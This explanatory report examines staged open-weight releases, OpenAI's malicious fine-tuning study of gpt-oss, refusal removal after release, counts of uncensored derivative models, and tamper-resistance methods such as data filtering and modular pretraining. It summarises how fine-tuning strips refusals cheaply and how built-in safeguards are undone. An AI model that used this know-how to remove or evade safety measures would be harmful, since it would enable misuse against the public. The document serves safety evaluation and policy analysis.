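In 2019, OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in stages over nine months, starting with a small version and ending with the largest. Each stage irreversibly released a different, somewhat stronger model, so there were several gates. In more recent staged releases, the early stages usually provide served access to the same model whose weights are published later.

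Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in this way. On 14 August 2026, it announced that it would delay the weights by two weeks for safety work and that selected security partners would use the model first, in controlled settings. It opened the API to customers on 19 August, and the Chinese business news service Yicai reported that day, in *智谱：GLM-5.3 API即日起正式上线* (2026), that the weights would follow on 28 August. Z.AI later published them, and the model's Hugging Face page showed about 410,000 downloads in a month. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who said that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying an open release. Wagner's organisation wrote a risk framework with Z.AI, so he is not a disinterested observer, but the delay itself is documented.

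Only some of what a developer does during such a delay lasts beyond publication. If security partners use early access to find and fix flaws in their software, the fixes remain in place. Z.AI said that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel. Z.AI also trained the model to reject malicious requests and reserved its most sensitive abilities for vetted partners, but these measures could not last because, as the company acknowledged, it would be unable to control how people modified or used the published weights.

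Two weeks is also a short time for repairs. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before disclosing it publicly, and many users install the fix much later than that.

Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, which competes with Z.AI, responded to the launch by warning that open-weight models with near-leading cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) contrasts Z.AI's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register for as long as they use the most cyber-capable models. The contrast is fair because OpenAI and Anthropic can keep their restrictions in place for as long as they serve the model, while Z.AI could no longer enforce its own once it had published the weights.

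Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 followed a similar order, though apparently for other reasons. Moonshot began serving the model in mid-July 2026. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reported that demand soon exceeded the company's computing capacity, so within three days it stopped accepting new subscribers. Publishing the weights would let other companies run the model on their own machines and spread it much further than Moonshot could alone, so publishing early had a large and immediate benefit for Moonshot. It released the weights on 27 July (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*).

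The gap of about eleven days between the two steps gave government testers some time to assess the served model. On 23 July, the British and American testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, published their joint *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On average, K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step simulated attack "The Last Ones", compared with 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, so it could sometimes break into a small, weakly defended network by itself. On ExploitBench, it never achieved the most serious kind of attack, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the best models did so in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

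This evidence was useful and arrived before publication. But the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the two bodies could run, and their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability came from a single benchmark. AISI had planned to wait until the weights came out to test K3 on the same basis as other open-weight models. Moonshot had already announced a release for the end of July, and it released the weights on schedule, four days after the results appeared.

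An early stage is a gate only if a bad result would stop publication, and neither case shows that it would have. If the developer will publish on the announced date whatever happens, the stage is only a period of preparation. Developers can still delay after announcing a date, as OpenAI did when it postponed gpt-oss in the week before its planned launch. Thinking Machines says that its stages need not end in open weights and that a model it holds back today could become safe enough to release later as defences improve. But it admits that it has not yet worked out what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next.

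Staged release therefore adds gates for served access, which the developer can close again, but it leaves one final gate for the weights. The earlier stages improve the evidence available at that gate. Their quasi-option value depends on how much danger they can expose while the developer can still cancel publication.

### What served use cannot reveal

Served access exposes some dangers well. Thousands of users will find jailbreaks and unexpected uses that a small team would miss, and the provider can see them in its traffic. Users can also build scaffolding around the model, so the provider may learn what it can do with better tools.

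Once the publication date is known, however, someone who wants to misuse the model gains little by trying it on a monitored service on 20 August if they can download it on 28 August and work unobserved. Two weeks with little misuse on the API are therefore weak evidence that few people intend harm. For the same reason, a developer that wants to learn from how people use the API may do better not to announce a date.

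Users with ordinary served access also cannot change the weights, so they cannot train away the model's refusals or teach it new skills, as they can after publication. K3's refusals did not stop the testers from attempting attacks, so in that respect their results were close to what an attacker would experience. But the results covered only K3 as Moonshot had trained it. GLM-5.3's scores suggest how much such results can change with further training.

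Thinking Machines proposes hosted fine-tuning as a stage between ordinary API access and open weights. Customers train the model with their own data and methods, while the weights stay on the provider's computers. The developer can see how the model changes when outsiders modify it, and can still monitor the work and revoke access. Hosted fine-tuning also allows more misuse than an ordinary API, because a customer may train the model to be harmful. The people the developer most needs to learn about are again likely to wait for the open weights, because a provider that monitors fine-tuning will see their training data.

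Vetted researchers who receive the weights can test the model most thoroughly. They can fine-tune it without the provider's restrictions, edit its internal workings and search for the limits of its capabilities. Their tests come closest to the conditions after publication, but they have weeks and a limited budget, while later users have years. Unlike the other stages, this one also risks a leak that would make the weights public, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model.

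## Testing the worst case before release: the gpt-oss study

A developer can learn some of what outsiders might do with its weights by doing it first. Before publication, it makes the most dangerous version of the model it can, tests that version, and uses the result to decide whether to release the weights. If this works, a single test also covers changes other people make later, and the assumption that the tested model matches the ones people use holds well enough to rely on.

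OpenAI made the most thorough published attempt to test the worst case before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Until then, developers had typically estimated the harm from an open-weight release by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that such figures describe only the released version, which a determined attacker can change. They fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a method they called malicious fine-tuning (MFT). OpenAI did not release the resulting models.

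### Estimating a maximum

Worst-case capability is a maximum. For an attacker with budget b, it is the highest score on a dangerous task that any affordable modification could produce:

C(b) = the maximum of score(m), over every modification m that costs at most b

Testers can try only some of these modifications, so their best score is a lower limit on C(b), apart from measurement error. The true maximum could be much higher. A developer that wants to treat its result as an upper limit has to argue that its staff are at least as good at this work as attackers will be. OpenAI could reasonably argue that in August 2025 because it used the training methods behind its own leading models. The argument weakens as those methods spread and improve.

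The developer can then publish if

best tested score + safety margin < danger threshold

The margin has to cover noise in the tests, modifications the testers missed, and better methods that appear after publication. Testers can calculate the noise from their data but have to use judgement for the rest.

### The attacker OpenAI assumed

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker also has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and an algorithm strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. The attacker can do a lot of further training but cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

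Few developers describe an attacker in this much detail. Zhang surveyed the safety policies of twelve companies and found that many use labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without explaining them, and that some describe no attacker at all. The AI company Magic was unusually specific, describing a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. OpenAI's attacker has at least as much money and more skill, but no stated time limit.

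The assumption that the attacker couldn't train such a model from scratch is weaker. According to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to about $4 million, also a seven-figure sum. An attacker near the top of the assumed budget could have paid for a similar run if it worked the first time. Such an attacker would mainly lack expertise and data, and both are becoming easier to get.

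### Two kinds of malicious fine-tuning

The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to near 0%, and it kept its general abilities. This was unsurprising, since earlier research had removed refusals from other open-weight models.

Wallace and colleagues then trained the model to be better at dangerous work. For biology, they combined expert material with practice searching the web. For cybersecurity, they had the model practise on hacking challenges in a controlled environment. They note that someone could accidentally produce a similar increase in ability while fine-tuning a model for ordinary science or security work.

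They compared the results with two sets of models:

- OpenAI's o3, a served model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" danger level in both fields. In biology, a model reaches High if it could give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 that did not refuse.
- Three open-weight models that people could already download: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The researchers did not fine-tune these.

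The comparison with o3 bears on absolute risk, and the comparison with the open-weight models bears on marginal risk.

### Results in biology

The biology training worked, although most of the gain came from removing refusals and from better use of the web.

| Test | Expert benchmark | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | 80% | 1 point higher |
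| ProtocolQA: finding mistakes in published lab protocols | 54% | Lower |
| TroubleshootingBench: finding mistakes in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | Lower |
| Written answers on the stages of making a biological weapon | About 20% | Lower |

The fine-tuned model exceeded the expert benchmark only on the written answers, where the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned model's one-point lead over o3 on the first test means little. The researchers used a near-final version of gpt-oss. In the model card, which covers the release version, o3 scored higher on that test too.

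SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web access. SecureBio also judged the fine-tuned model less reliable than o3 overall, with shallower answers.

Parity with o3 left OpenAI little margin below the High threshold. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes o3 as close to that threshold. In July 2025, the month before it published gpt-oss, OpenAI had already begun treating a newer hosted model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. A moderate improvement in methods could therefore matter more in biology than the study's reassuring conclusion suggests. However, gpt-oss cannot read images, which limits how much it can help with laboratory work.

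The study also tested whether removing dangerous knowledge from the training data had helped. OpenAI had roughly halved the material from several biology-related datasets before training gpt-oss. It had not done this for o4-mini, a served model with similar general abilities. After the researchers removed the refusals from both models, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so halving the data had little visible effect.

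Wallace and colleagues find this partly reassuring, because if the missing data made so little difference, attackers may not gain much by putting it back. But they concede that further training on the removed documents might produce larger gains than their own method did. The two models differ in other ways, which could hide a small effect, and a model may learn most of the same facts from the half that remains. The result is therefore weak evidence against data filtering in general, and Casper and colleagues cite other studies in which stricter filtering reduced dangerous biological knowledge.

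### Results in cybersecurity

The cyber training achieved much less. The researchers trained the model on 264 easier challenges and kept professional-level ones for the final test. The model's score on the professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's, by three percentage points according to the model card. The researchers also tested models on five simulated networks, where a model had to carry out a whole attack. Without hints, every model they tested, including o3, scored 0%.

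The measures that had helped in biology did little for cybersecurity. The original model never refused OpenAI's cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Web access hardly helped either, because the fine-tuned model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. Most of its failures came from managing time badly, making mistakes with tools and abandoning promising approaches too early, which have little to do with hacking. gpt-oss had already been trained extensively for this kind of multi-step work, so some extra training in one field made little difference.

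The researchers also tried training the model on examples of successful attacks and having it choose the best of several possible next steps. Neither method added more than four percentage points.

An attacker can also simply try again. To estimate how far this would go, the researchers fitted a curve to the share of challenges that the model solved at least once in k attempts:

share solved = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

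Here p is the chance of success on a single attempt, and α reflects how similar the attempts are. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If α is smaller, the model tends to repeat its mistakes and retrying helps less. In a hypothetical case where p is 5%, the model would solve 46% of the challenges with twelve independent attempts at each, but only 16% if α were 0.5.

From this curve, the researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. Needing that many attempts would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live network, but it may be practical for a well-funded group searching open-source code for flaws on its own machines, where nobody notices the failures.

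The figure of 367 is only a rough guide. OpenAI's standard cyber tests used 16 attempts per challenge, so the estimate probably extrapolates far beyond the data. The formula also assumes that the model would solve every challenge given enough attempts. If some challenges are beyond its ability, the true number is higher. But cheaper computing makes several hundred attempts affordable to more people.

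### The decision to publish

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after fine-tuning with the company's best methods. OpenAI also concluded that publishing the weights would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models. On most tests, at least one existing model already scored as well as gpt-oss or nearly as well. Two of those models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, were released during the study. OpenAI published the weights, and Wallace and colleagues report that the results contributed to that decision.

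The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its rivals, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. An attacker could also have improved Kimi K2 or DeepSeek R1, so a fair comparison would have used fine-tuned versions of those models too. This makes the conclusion about marginal risk more cautious, but it doesn't affect the conclusion about absolute risk, which depends on how well the researchers brought out the abilities of gpt-oss.

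Wallace and colleagues accept that they may have fallen short there. Their training data was fairly small and left out important skills; for instance, it included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their scaffolding consisted of basic browser and terminal tools, although other researchers had already improved results by having a model delegate tasks to helper agents. Since many of the model's cyber failures came from poor planning and a lack of persistence, better scaffolding might have helped more than further training did.

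### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to examine its methods before release. METR saw an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and results from applying MFT to o4-mini. OpenAI then ran the experiments on gpt-oss with the reviewers' comments in mind.

METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. It reports that OpenAI counted nine as adopted, although METR's table lists eight. Some of the recommendations improved the study. METR asked for training data that more closely resembled ProtocolQA, and OpenAI added lab protocols with deliberate mistakes in them. METR also asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, whose earlier version had overstated how well models performed. OpenAI corrected the test and reran all the models.

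OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. Those limits may be sensible for a review before a launch, but attackers have no such deadline. These limits ruled out large new datasets and months of work on scaffolding, the kinds of improvement most likely to show that the estimate was too low.

METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for when a model counts as High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or its reasoning. The result can reverse depending on which expert score the models are compared with. On the multiple-choice test of hands-on knowledge, every model in the model card beat 63%, the score of an expert at about the 80th percentile, but none beat 80%, the experts' joint score when their most common answer to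 each question was used. Without the thresholds, outsiders can't tell how close the fine-tuned model came to High or how much room OpenAI left for later improvements.

The review also left out organisations that might modify the model with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for legitimate reasons and then publishes the new weights. A novice could download the result without the start-up's skills or money. The worst case for novice misuse therefore depends on the most capable organisation willing to publish a modified version.

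METR reviewed OpenAI's methods and records but did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its text. METR removed a reference to the confidential draft at OpenAI's request, but it reports that its conclusions did not change. The UK AI Security Institute recommends audits with full access to a model, because testing only its inputs and outputs cannot show what modification might do. METR's review was a weaker check than an independent attempt to fine-tune the model would have been.

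### What the study can bound

The study supports the claim that in August 2025, a skilled team with a few million dollars and methods no better than OpenAI's probably could not have made gpt-oss-120b much more dangerous than o3. This was useful to know before the irreversible step of releasing the weights, and much more informative than a refusal rate.

It gives less protection against each of the following:

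- *Larger organisations.* Tse and colleagues include attackers with expertise, data and computing comparable to the developer's own. OpenAI's assumed attacker falls short of that.
- *Other modifications.* Casper and colleagues list several that researchers have studied less than fine-tuning, such as merging two models or editing a model's internal workings directly.
- *Later methods.* The study used the training techniques and tools of mid-2025, but attackers can use whatever comes later.
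- *Real-world harm.* Most of the tests were harmless substitutes for dangerous work. A high score does not prove that a model could help someone complete an attack, and a low score may reflect a poor choice of test.

A developer could allow for some of this by demanding a larger margin, such as refusing to publish unless its fine-tuned model stayed well below a model that was itself safely below the threshold. gpt-oss would probably have passed this rule in cybersecurity, where it failed every simulated attack when given no hints, but it might well have fallen short in biology.

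### Evidence since the release

Later events confirm that users can remove the refusals. CFG, a European think tank, reports in *Can open weight models ever be safe* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards have appeared since its release. Most people who want such a version therefore no longer need to know how to make one.

There is less evidence about dangerous abilities. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compared a Meta coding model with three other open-weight models, including an unmodified gpt-oss-120b. Each model had ten attempts at every task. gpt-oss solved 11 of 40 professional-level hacking challenges and two of 12 harder tasks that required exploiting flaws in programs. It did not fully break into any of ten practice machines, even though Meta described the vulnerabilities and the steps to take. These results fit OpenAI's description of gpt-oss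 as having limited cyber ability.

OpenAI had found that the original gpt-oss model never refused cyber tasks in OpenAI's tests, but Meta noticed that the model sometimes gave general advice without carrying out the attack. Meta suspected that this "soft refusal" had lowered the model's score. If so, removing these refusals through fine-tuning might improve its hacking more than OpenAI's tests suggested. Meta didn't fine-tune gpt-oss, so its results don't show whether this would happen.

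Z.AI got large gains from further training of GLM-5.3, so OpenAI's cyber result may not apply to other models. The gains don't contradict the study, but they suggest that each developer has to measure the effect of further training on its own model.

The evidence so far is consistent with OpenAI's estimate but barely tests its most important part. Testing that part properly would require an outside team to spend a comparable sum on making gpt-oss more dangerous and to publish the results. A criminal group or government that made the same attempt would have strong reasons to hide it, so the lack of public reports is only weakly reassuring.

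### Similar tests in 2026

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Thinking Machines has since reported a more limited version of this testing, while Meta left it out.

| Model | Removed refusals before testing | Trained for dangerous abilities | Published scores for the modified model |
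|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines) | Yes | Not reported | No |
| Code World Model (Meta) | No | No | No modified model |

Thinking Machines removed the refusals from both Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small. Neither the company's account of the tests nor its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives scores for the modified models, so outsiders cannot check how they compared with other open-weight models. The tests also covered only capabilities Inkling already had. Training it on specialised data may make it more capable, and the published results do not show by how much.

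Meta said it left out malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. It called fine-tuning a valuable direction and plans to include it in future tests. It also acknowledged that a fuller test of cyber abilities would have included fine-tuning, since some models had described attacks without carrying them out. Meta published the weights after concluding that its model was no more dangerous than others already available.

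Most malicious users probably lack that expertise, but Tse and colleagues stress that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to run. In their framework, worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning is a necessary step before an open-weight release. Meta's test would not meet that standard, and Thinking Machines' would meet it only in part.

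## Fine-tuning after release

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss covered what one skilled team could do in the weeks before publication, whereas outsiders can go on training published weights for as long as they like. How much this weakens the gate depends on what a modification changes:

- *Removing refusals.* The model already has a dangerous ability but refuses requests to use it, and further training makes it comply.
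- *Bringing out ability.* The model has learned something that it doesn't show in ordinary use, and a little training makes it usable.
- *Adding ability.* Substantial training on new data teaches the model something it had not learned.

### Removing refusals

Testers can be almost certain that somebody will remove the refusals. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models. It excluded results where a model lost more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because an incompetent model poses little threat. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, after which it scored above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rates how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests. Five of the 21 were versions of Meta's Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened against this kind of attack.

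Those models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters (individual weights). The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point cautions that removing refusals from the largest models may not work and can damage them. But Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* cites an April 2026 study by Yong and colleagues in which this largely worked on Kimi K2.5, a leading open-weight model from Moonshot AI. Fine-tuning reduced its refusals on a standard set of harmful requests from 100% to 5%. According to the article *Kimi K2.5*, this took one tester about ten hours and less than $500 of computing, and the model kept its core abilities.

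Many ready-made versions without safeguards are available, and not only of gpt-oss. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counted 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards between January 2024 and March 2026. Other users had turned these into 8,164 compressed copies, many of which run on ordinary computers. About 89 new originals appeared each month before November 2025, and about 338 after somebody released a tool that automates the removal.

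These counts are rough. 10a Labs used an AI model to classify the entries and did not check its accuracy against human judgement. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reported about 7,000 models without safeguards, and *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported more than 6,500 in July 2026. The sources define and count the models differently, so the figures do not show a decline.

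They do not measure harm either. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended a model without safeguards. It classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious, such as those built for fraud or writing malware. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, and the largest group was general chatbots.

Developers can remove a model's refusals soon after its weights are published. Three days after Z.AI was due to publish the weights of GLM-5.3, a start-up called Abliteration launched a version without the refusals. 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026) reports that the company offers it for offensive cyber work and security testing, which mainstream models often refuse to do.

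Testing before release can still work as a gate if testers assume from the start that the published model will refuse nothing, as OpenAI and Thinking Machines did. But a developer that bases its decision on refusal rates is relying on a safeguard that fine-tuning may remove within a week of release.

People can also weaken refusals by accident. Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can erode a model's safeguards. A company that adapts a model for customer service could therefore make it less safe without noticing. The original developer can warn about this, but only the company can test its own version.

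### Bringing out ability that is already there

A finished model may have abilities that standard tests do not reveal, which Casper and colleagues call a capability overhang. They note that fine-tuning a model on a few examples, or letting it reason for longer, has produced significantly better results than its developer advertised.

Unlearning tries to delete dangerous knowledge from a finished model, but often leaves some of it hidden there. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of hostile fine-tuning, where each step adjusts the weights on a small batch of examples. A model could hardly learn a scientific field from a few batches, so the quick recovery suggests that unlearning had suppressed the knowledge without removing it.

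Developers can look for hidden abilities by fine-tuning the model as an outsider would. This usually takes little data and money, so a developer can try about as many variations as most attackers could afford. OpenAI found most of its biology gains on gpt-oss this way.

The results of these tests depend on how carefully testers work. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, since a poorly tuned attack can make a weak safeguard look strong. They also found that without the limit on lost performance, some models complied with harmful requests but had lost much of the competence that would make their answers useful. Testers therefore need to measure compliance and competence in the same modified model.

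### Adding new ability

The effects of substantial further training are much harder to predict. Such training made GLM much better at hacking but barely improved gpt-oss, and a tester who knows both results still can't say how much the next model would gain.

There is also no obvious point at which to stop looking. An organisation with enough data and computing could teach almost any model almost anything, but it could then have trained a model of its own, and the published weights would have contributed little. One way to measure what a release contributes is to ask how much effort it saves:

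saving = cost of reaching an ability from scratch − cost of reaching it from the published weights

A model with poor scores can still be dangerous by this measure if it saves an attacker most of the work of building a harmful one. Before release, a developer can only guess at the resources an attacker would need with or without the weights, and the resources needed with them will probably fall. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that expertise is a fragile barrier because AI companies are trying to build systems that can automate AI research. An attacker with such a system could have it do much of the engineering and would then mostly need money and data.

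Modifying image models after release can lead to serious harm. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. In his 2025 talk, Casper said that offenders prefer open models because they can run them offline on their own devices, where there is little opportunity for moderation.

The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports that the British charity identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* puts the number of videos alone at 3,443, up from 13 in 2024, and notes that many more open video models became available in 2025. The totals partly depend on where the charity's analysts looked and what the public reported, and they don't separate open-weight models from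 served ones. The charity also says that offenders can fine-tune models on photographs of real abuse. Testing the original image model at release could not have shown everything that such training would add. The people who did it presumably had far fewer resources than Z.AI, so adding a harmful ability does not always take a large organisation.

### Safeguards built into the weights

A developer can try to make harmful modifications more difficult. Tamper resistance is the amount of further training that a safeguard in the weights survives. Researchers measure it in training steps, cost, or tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes).

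Safeguards that developers add after the main training have a poor record of resisting fine-tuning. Their inventors often report that they withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues found that when outsiders attacked these safeguards, even the best lasted only several hundred training steps. Those that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. A developer's own figure for tamper resistance therefore deserves little trust until somebody else has tried to break the safeguard.

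Another approach is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after filtering documents related to the misuse of biology out of the training data for some of them. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of all documents, including many harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The filtered models did much worse on questions about biology relevant to weapons, but the researchers saw no loss in unrelated subjects.

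O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on scientific text about the missing topics. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid one of the safeguards added after training. Filtering therefore also protects against users accidentally undoing a safeguard.

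After filtering, an attacker who wants the missing knowledge has to add it to the model, because the model has little hidden ability to bring out.

The filtered models could still make good use of a passage containing the answer when the researchers included it in the prompt. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model may add little. That seems less reassuring when the person is a novice who can find a technical paper but not understand it.

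Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with crime. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit hacking ability, which overlaps heavily with the skills defenders need. Even in biology, OpenAI's milder filtering of gpt-oss had little visible effect.

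#### Results from 2026

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to strengthen filtering. They trained models on filtered text and, at regular intervals, also trained them to do worse on some of the removed documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They then counted how many tokens of medical text they had to train each model on before it predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did.

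| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

In the largest model, the attack had to be about 20 times as long with suppression as with filtering alone, and this advantage grew with model size. By this measure, an attacker could still undo the safeguard in that model with about 0.01% as much text as the roughly 20 billion tokens it had trained on. Suppression also made the models somewhat worse at biology, which overlaps with medicine.

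Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found that filtering is cheap to reverse when the attacker has the right data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, they studied models that learn patterns in protein sequences much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. Training models of up to 3 billion parameters without viral proteins made them worse at predicting those proteins' properties, but fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance. Fine-tuning cost more for larger models, but only about $80 for the largest.

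Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that somebody could reverse the filtering in the *Deep Ignorance* models for less than $100, again assuming that a suitable dataset is available. O'Brien and colleagues had already conceded that 300 million tokens is not very much, and expected good data to become the main obstacle. As a guide, they cite a cost of more than $200,000 for creating the harmless biology, chemistry and cybersecurity datasets and tests they drew on. They suggest that collecting data for an attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars.

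If they are right, making the training run longer may achieve less than it appears to. If the data costs $50,000 and the run costs $50, a safeguard that makes the run 20 times as long adds $950, which increases the total by about 2%. The safeguard would help far more if the attacker also needed 20 times as much original text. But only one person has to pay for the data. Anyone who obtains a copy of the dataset pays only for the run, and anyone who downloads the finished derivative pays for neither.

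*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), by the company AE Studio with Anthropic, tested a method that makes dangerous knowledge easier to separate from the rest of what a model knows. The method gives the model a small removable module for each sensitive subject and, during training, steers what the model learns about that subject into that module. A developer could keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted users and delete the modules before publishing the weights.

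In a model with 800 million parameters, the researchers created modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Deleting the modules worked nearly as well as never training on the material, and the deletion resisted malicious fine-tuning well, whereas a model that had undergone unlearning recovered the knowledge almost completely. The results held for models of up to 5 billion parameters. Larger models lost more of the removed knowledge relative to a complete model of the same size, but they still did better on those subjects than smaller models did.

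AE Studio reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has cited the work as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. Anthropic describes the results as preliminary, has not used the method in any production model, and is unsure whether it ever will. Modules may let a developer offer different versions of a model more cheaply. Their protection resembles that of filtering, so an attacker with good data can probably overcome it in the same way.

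### When a derivative becomes a new model

Publishing a derivative is as irreversible as publishing the original. If the derivative differs enough from the model the developer tested, it arguably needs its own test and release decision, but it is hard to decide how much difference is enough.

The amount of further training is a poor measure of danger, though it is easy to count and some rules use it. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. A company could use a thousand times as many tokens as that attack to teach a model Icelandic without making it any more dangerous. A threshold high enough to exclude the Icelandic model would also exclude almost every modification described above.

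A change in ability is a better sign that a modified model should count as a new release. Z.AI treated GLM-5.3 as a new release even though it kept the old base model, which was clearly right given the jump in hacking ability. But someone has to test for such a change, and a hobbyist who publishes a modified model usually can't test whether it helps with biological weapons.

Under a more practical rule, based on worst-case testing, a derivative needs a new gate if it goes beyond the modifications that the original test covered. OpenAI tested gpt-oss without refusals, so somebody who only removes the refusals creates no untested danger. The biology start-up in METR's example would go well beyond OpenAI's test and should run a new one. The rule works only if the original developer publishes what it tried, including the data, budget and resulting scores. OpenAI published much of this, but Thinking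 Machines left out the scores, so a company that adapts Inkling cannot easily tell whether its version is still within the tested range.

Somebody also has to carry out the test and act on the result. Few of the people who modify models are likely to have the means or the wish to test for catastrophic risks. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 producers of models without safeguards, and 61% of them had published only one. Companies are easier to hold responsible. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned a version of a Mistral model that refuses very few requests, and other users then made 73 repackaged copies of it. Abliteration's version of GLM-5.3 will not write about child sexual abuse or self-harm, but the company chose those limits itself, and the voluntary safety checks that the US government introduced in August 2026 don't cover open models.

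Hosting sites could also act as a gate. Hugging Face has a content policy, but Stokel-Walker reports that it removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many similar ones stayed up. Casper and colleagues note that such sites host so many models that they struggle to find the ones that break their rules. Researchers are developing tools that infer from the weights whether one model descends from another. These tools could help a site trace the derivatives of a model known to be dangerous.

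A site might achieve more by focusing on the people who repackage models, because three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs found. The effect would still be limited. One of those accounts, with 936 copies, later disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but 10a Labs says further copies remain in circulation.

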